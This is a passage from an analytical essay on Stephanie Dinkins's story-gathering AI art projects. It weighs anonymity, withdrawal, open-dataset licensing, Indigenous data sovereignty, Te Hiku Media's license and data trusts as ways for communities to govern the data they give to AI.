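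A clear notice beside the phones would partly answer this objection, because visitors could read it and decide not to pick up the receiver. A photograph with Leeman's interview shows wall text near the telephones, but the caption doesn't give the wording. The FAQ is dated January 15, 2026, nearly four months after the opening, so it can't have informed callers before then.

The promise of anonymity is also weaker than it sounds. ICA San José tells callers in its FAQ that no names or personal identifiers are attached to their words, but people say names when they talk, and they tell stories about relatives who aren't on the line. Even without names, an account of a particular church, street and year may identify someone to her neighbors. Dinkins prizes specific, unpolished stories, and the details that make them valuable are often the ones that identify the speaker. Removing those details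 would protect people but cause the flattening she objects to.

Dinkins doesn't explain in either FAQ whether contributors can withdraw a story, who holds the data or who decides how it is used. The app may have terms that cover these points, but she doesn't mention any in the FAQs. The museum refers to "community ownership" in its press release without naming an owner. Quick notes that the exhibition's title plays on the kind of legal trust that protects assets for beneficiaries, but Dinkins names no trustees in the FAQs. These omissions are a serious gap by the standard of transparency in her own glossary.

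Anonymity makes withdrawal harder too. If Dinkins's team does strip and shuffle the stories, it may be unable to find one that a contributor wants removed. The app could easily fix this by giving each contributor a random code and storing it with the story, so that she could later ask to have the story deleted without giving her name.

### The open dataset

In October 2025, Stony Brook University reported that Dinkins was working with its computer science and art faculty and students to begin turning the stories into an open dataset. In its March 2026 issue, Scientific American quoted her saying that the next step was a widely distributed dataset that others could use to fine-tune or train their own systems. She was starting to ask computer scientists how to make the stories usable without "denaturing" them. As of late 2026, there is no sign that she has released the dataset. Schmidt Sciences,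 which funds her work, lists a 2024 interview as the only product of her fellowship.

The size of the eventual dataset is also unknown, since neither More Art's project page nor the museum's gives a number of contributions. Dinkins told Scientific American that she wants to know what would happen if training data mimicked the global population. Her volunteers can't supply such data, because they are mostly people who walked past a plaza in Brooklyn or chose to visit a gallery in San José. They could still supply their own accounts of themselves, which large datasets lack.

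Contributors shouldn't be surprised by a public release, because the FAQs describe a commons made by and for the public, and the museum announced before the exhibition opened that the data would become publicly accessible. Commercial training could surprise them, though. Someone who read "None of this is for commercial use" would reasonably expect that no company would build a product with her story, no matter who passed it on.

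Dinkins could release the stories under a license that forbids commercial use, like the Creative Commons license on the free catalogue *On Love & Data*. But outsiders can rarely tell what a company has trained on, so a breach would be hard to prove. A company that obeyed the license would leave the stories out of its products, including the chatbots that most people use. Dinkins wants AI to know people "from the inside out", but keeping her promise would mean that many of the most influential systems could not learn from the stories.

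She could instead have a university hold the stories and share them only with applicants who sign an agreement, much as Howard set guidelines for institutions that use its speech recordings. Someone would then at least be checking how the data is treated, which fits what she told Leeman, that a system doesn't deserve our data unless it can care for it correctly. But she would have to give up on an open dataset in the usual sense, one that anyone can download and use for any purpose.

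Dinkins can't easily ask past contributors to accept new terms, because she promised not to keep a record of who they were. The safest course is to withhold their stories from companies and to ask future contributors, as a separate question, whether companies may train AI on theirs.

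## Whether communities should give, govern or withhold their data

All of this assumes that people have a good reason to give AI their stories in the first place. Dinkins knows that many doubt it. She told Scientific American that her quest is to convince people that gifting is a good idea, when what they hear everywhere is that companies are taking their data and exploiting them. She agrees that companies are doing this. Her argument for giving anyway runs roughly as follows:

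1. Companies and governments will build systems that describe a community whether or not it takes part.
2. If its members contribute nothing, the descriptions will come from outsiders.
3. Stories that members choose to give would make the descriptions truer, and the members would be better off.
4. So communities should give their stories, on their own terms.

Companies don't wait for communities to take part. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, according to New Straits Times (2023). Whisper also complicates the argument for giving data, because most of the Māori audio presumably came from Māori speakers. A system can therefore learn from a community's own words and still leave the community with no say in it. Giving data might correct how outsiders describe a community, but it doesn't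 reduce their control over the system.

Dinkins says least about why giving data would leave people better off. If enough stories did improve AI, everyone in the community would benefit, including those who gave nothing, while the givers and the relatives they talk about would lose privacy. Withholding has a similar problem, because a company can guess a good deal about you from the data your neighbors give. In *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (2024), Kukutai points out that individual data rights do little against companies that can draw inferences about whole groups. One person's choice to give or withhold data affects other people, which is a reason for communities to decide together, but Dinkins's projects ask people one at a time.

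### An argument in Brooklyn

Dinkins defended the gifting of data against two friendly critics in September 2025, at the library discussion where she recited the poem from the bacteria. The transcript, More Art's *Who Tells the Future?* (2025), opens with Micaela Martegani of More Art urging the audience to give their stories to the shipping container downstairs. The panel then discussed whether people should give their stories at all.

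Dinkins said that her family "knows things that this nation needs to know", and that people might give a system something so that it can hold them. Idris Brewster, who runs an augmented-reality archive of Black and brown history, asked whether "they" deserve to know, apparently meaning both the machines and the people behind them. Nzinga Simmons, the moderator, added, "Do they deserve our gifts?" Dinkins replied, "I don't think they deserve it, but I think I deserve it." She has tried living in other countries and always comes back, so she would rather change the place she lives in than leave. She also admitted that she wavers between thinking that people should do this and thinking that they shouldn't do it at all.

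Brewster had just come from a meeting in Paris with 15 computer scientists and 15 humanities scholars. When he mentioned there that he was working with the Baldwin family on their data, he saw eyes light up and decided he couldn't hand the data over. He finds it very weird to hear ChatGPT speak Patois, and he called this kind of mimicry an evolving form of "digital colonialism".

Olivia McKayla Ross, an artist and archivist from Queens, has taught a class called Advanced Secret Keeping, partly because she fears that the dominant culture will kill people who can't keep secrets from it. She values encryption because its safety depends on mathematics rather than on a company's good intentions.

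Dinkins's reply deals well with the question of who deserves what. People often give things to institutions that haven't earned them, because they need something in return. A woman who distrusts her hospital still tells the doctor her symptoms. But the doctor has a duty to keep them private, and she can sue if he doesn't. Dinkins's contributors can't enforce any such duty against a company that gets their stories. They may well deserve better AI, but that is no reason to expect their gift to produce it.

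Better AI also has uses that the people who give their data may not want. A speech recognizer that makes fewer mistakes with Black speakers will transcribe both their dictation and their phone calls from prison more accurately. A model trained on many Patois speakers can help a Jamaican caller, but a company can also use it to write advertisements in Patois without paying any Jamaican. ICA San José's *Data Trust* (2025), the museum's page on the exhibition, describes the contributing communities as both undervalued and "oversurveilled". Giving more data might help them be valued but also increase the surveillance.

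Secrecy avoids both dangers, since nobody can train a model on a message they can't read. But it does nothing about the descriptions that outsiders are already producing, and it can cut a community off from its own knowledge. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, warns in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) that people who withhold knowledge to protect it may end up keeping it from their own descendants.

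### Who has authority over the data

Te Hiku is part of a movement for Indigenous data sovereignty. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron, 2024) describes this as upholding Indigenous peoples' rights to "govern the collection, ownership, and application" of datasets created with or about them, their lands and their non-human relations. These rights therefore cover information that governments and companies hold, as well as a community's own archive.

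The movement's best-known rules are the CARE principles, which Indigenous scholars and their allies drafted at a workshop in Botswana in 2018. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, explain the four letters:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous nations and communities must be able to use the data and gain from it.
- Authority to control: they set the rules for governing it, and take part in decisions about data that others hold.
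- Responsibility: anyone who works with the data must build respectful relationships with the people it came from, and help them develop their own skills with data.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples themselves assess the benefits, harms and possible future uses.

The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance were written to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Their drafters acknowledge a tension between protecting Indigenous rights and supporting open data.

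Dinkins's radical care also involves asking whom a system serves and harms. The CARE principles add a rule about who decides the answer. In her public projects, Dinkins and her team decide, as far as the published terms show.

Dinkins couldn't copy the Māori arrangement directly. Kukutai explains that Māori have tribes with political and economic power, and an 1840 treaty that upholds their authority over their treasures, which many now take to include data. The people who walked past a shipping container in Brooklyn have no council that could decide for them, and no single body represents Black Americans.

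"Data sovereignty" fits Dinkins's work only loosely, and it doesn't seem to be her usual term. It appears in a third-person biography of her on the Onassis Foundation's website, but she didn't use it in Brooklyn or with Scientific American. "Community-owned" is also closer to the museum's language than to hers. She talks about "small, community-minded data" and a data commons. Her wording is more accurate, since a commons doesn't need an owner, though somebody still has to make its rules.

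The term "data justice" also comes from a commentator, Mitra, who used it in the title of her catalogue essay. Dinkins's glossary has "technological justice". Data justice is the study and politics of how people are counted, represented and treated through data. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) sorts its cases by six pillars: power, equity, identity, participation, access and knowledge. Gifting is mainly about identity and knowledge. One case in the collection that includes power is a Māori board in Auckland, which drew up its own measures of wellbeing, based on Māori values, to hold the city council to account. The board settled on this purpose before it asked anyone for data. Because the data it needed barely existed, it also planned for Māori to lead the collecting.

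### A license that somebody can enforce

Te Hiku Media started as a radio station in 1990 and belongs to five tribes. It had thousands of hours of archived speech that were very slow to transcribe by hand, so it set out to teach computers the Māori language. In 2018 Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of audio in ten days, as *Power to the People?* (2022) recounts. They then had to stop corporations from obtaining the dataset.

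Te Hiku offers its speech tools through an API instead of publishing them for anyone to copy. The API lets a developer's program send in a recording and get text back without holding the model or the recordings used to train it. According to Kukutai, developers must sign a legally binding agreement before getting access, promising not to use the tools for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text and speech. If a developer broke the agreement, Te Hiku could cut off access and go to court. Dinkins would rarely have either option against somebody who had anonymously downloaded an open dataset.

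Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* takes its name from a Māori word for guardianship. It explains that most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so opening everything up would allow further colonization. This is a serious objection to Dinkins's planned open dataset, because organizations with engineers and powerful computers could do the most with it, and few of her contributors have either.

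Individual Māori speakers still give up a lot of control. When they share recordings through Te Hiku Media's pronunciation app, the organization becomes the guardian of the data and may use it to improve its models. These speakers are giving their data too, but to an organization that belongs to their tribes and has promised to use the recordings only in line with Māori values and for the good of the language.

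The agreement also binds only those who sign it. OpenAI did not sign, and it found more than four times as much Māori audio on the web as the speakers had recorded in those ten days. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognize collective privacy, so Kukutai concludes that Māori communities may be their own best defense. The position in the United States is similar. Michael Running Wolf, who works on speech recognition for Native American languages, points out in RNZ's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations but not beyond them, and that companies have no legal obligation to pay communities for data. He suggests an Indigenous data cooperative as one option, since it could pay communities.

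Even researchers who consult communities may use material those communities never agreed to share with them. For *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025), an Indigenous-owned consultancy designed pictures to get people talking. The researchers also used YouTube videos to write their transcription guidelines, and justified this by citing YouTube's terms of use. The guidelines contain no personal information, so the harm is probably slight. But a speaker who accepted those terms to post a video about her art wasn't deciding whether her speech should be used to develop speech technology.

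Some outsiders have accepted Te Hiku's terms voluntarily. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) puts all its data under Te Hiku's license, and Digital.govt.nz describes a New Zealand government lab that uses the license by default for cultural content.

Māori technologists are still pressing for control of their data. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Hill (2026) covers a workshop at the Indigenous Tech Summit by Amber Craig, who argues that Māori should keep control of their data because its value leaves the community when big technology companies get it. In *Teaching the machines to speak*, Harley (2025) reports that Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter Lucas-Jones, told a business forum that "there is no artificial intelligence without Indigenous data".

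That is too strong if taken literally, since a company could train a capable English model without a community's data. But where companies do need that data, the community can bargain. Dinkins came close to saying this in Brooklyn when she said that the technology "needs us so badly". If she is right, giving the data away first is an odd way to start. People could hold back their stories until companies agreed to payment, a share in the resulting tools or a veto over some uses. The bargain would fail if companies could find similar stories online, and judging by Whisper, they often can. It would be more likely to work with recordings that exist nowhere else, like the 40 hours behind *Not the Only One*.

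### What trustees would have to do

A legal data trust is one way for scattered people to bargain together. In a trust, trustees hold property or rights for the benefit of others, called beneficiaries. It is legally doubtful whether anyone can own data itself, so contributors would usually hand over related rights, such as the copyright in a recorded story. Trustees must follow the terms of the trust, take reasonable care, treat beneficiaries fairly, keep accounts and put beneficiaries' interests before their own. If they don't, a court can remove them or make them pay for any resulting loss.

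Suppose a company offers $50,000 to train a model on a trust's stories. The trustees would have to check whether the terms allow commercial use and whether the deal would benefit the contributors. A trustee who was also a paid adviser to the company would have to declare the conflict and normally stay out of the decision. In 2019 the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed that many data trusts should exist side by side, so that people could choose terms that suited them and move their data if they changed their minds.

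Dinkins's *Data Trust* doesn't appear to have any trustees. On its page about the work, the museum thanks its funders, the students who helped build the sculptures, a glass studio and the people who grew the plants, but it mentions nobody with a legal duty to contributors. The museum says the experience "works to cultivate trust, openness, and curiosity". Visitors could more safely feel this trust if somebody were answerable to them.

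An ordinary trust is awkward when contributors are anonymous, because a court needs to know who the beneficiaries are. Dinkins might be better served by a charitable trust, which has a public purpose rather than named beneficiaries. Her contributors could stay anonymous, and in the United States a state's attorney general could still hold the trustees to account.

Data for Black Lives, an American movement of activists and scientists, has also called for a trust, but for data that a company already holds. In a 2018 open letter, its co-founder, Yeshimabeit Milner, called on Facebook to commit anonymized data to a public data trust. Dinkins, by contrast, asks the public to give more. Milner's approach suits problems like sentencing software, where ProPublica, for instance, needed Broward County's records to examine COMPAS. But companies have little reason to agree unless a law makes them.

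### Refusing and taking part

For Dinkins, giving data can also be a way of refusing. In her FAQ for the Brooklyn project, she calls the contributed stories "acts of refusal" against systems that flatten or erase people. The *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (2019) combines the two in a similar way. Blackwood, a Canadian gallery that reprinted it, describes it as a set of "refusals and commitments". For example, its authors refuse to do work about minoritized people and commit to working with and for them. One of these scholars, Lisa Nakamura, also contributed an essay to Dinkins's catalogue.

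People are free to withhold their data only if they can do so without losing something important. Visitors to Dinkins's art installation could refuse because they lost nothing important by walking past it. An employee whose company transcribes every meeting is much less free to refuse, so she needs a law or a union more than encouragement.

Participation can also make a system look fair while the same people keep making the decisions. Mona Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in 2020. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an essay by the planner Sherry Arnstein, offers a way to check for it. Her ladder has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle and counted it as tokenism, because the people consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on their views.

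Dinkins told the Brooklyn audience that organizers have invited her to be the Black person, the woman and the disabled person "all rolled into one". She said she can usually tell when people only want to tick boxes, but she goes anyway so that younger people won't have to.

Dinkins's own projects sit lower on the ladder than her language suggests. Her glossary defines co-creation as sharing both design and decision-making. Contributors in Brooklyn decided what to say about themselves, but the published terms gave them no part in choosing the model or deciding who would get the dataset. That is close to consultation, whereas Te Hiku's tribes are near the top of the ladder. An art project doesn't need formal governance, and little harm follows while the stories stay on a plaza's screens. The contributors' lack of control would matter more if a company later trained a model on their stories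 and advertised it as built with the community.

The Yawanawa, an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, took part in AI on more definite terms when they began working in 2023 with Refik Anadol, an artist known for AI-generated abstractions. He used paintings by two Yawanawa sisters, Nawashahu and Mukashahu, as source images for a model that also responds to data from a nearby weather station. Di Liscia (2026), in *Why Did an Amazonian Indigenous Group Partner With Refik Anadol*, asked the participants how they reconciled the project with the damage that data centers and mining do to Indigenous lands. Chief Nixiwaka's answer was much like Dinkins's: "Technology won't stop growing just because we stay out." Mariana Maia, who helped set up the collaboration, acknowledged the contradiction but said taking part doesn't have to mean endorsing the industry.

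The sisters are known as the work's artists, and the proceeds are said to support their people's culture and community. Dinkins's contributors get anonymity instead of credit, and no money. The Yawanawa project had an easier task, because it involved a few known artists and something to sell. Nixiwaka also wants his people to carry the voice of the forest to the places where decisions are made, but a share in an artwork gives them no vote on where data centers are built.
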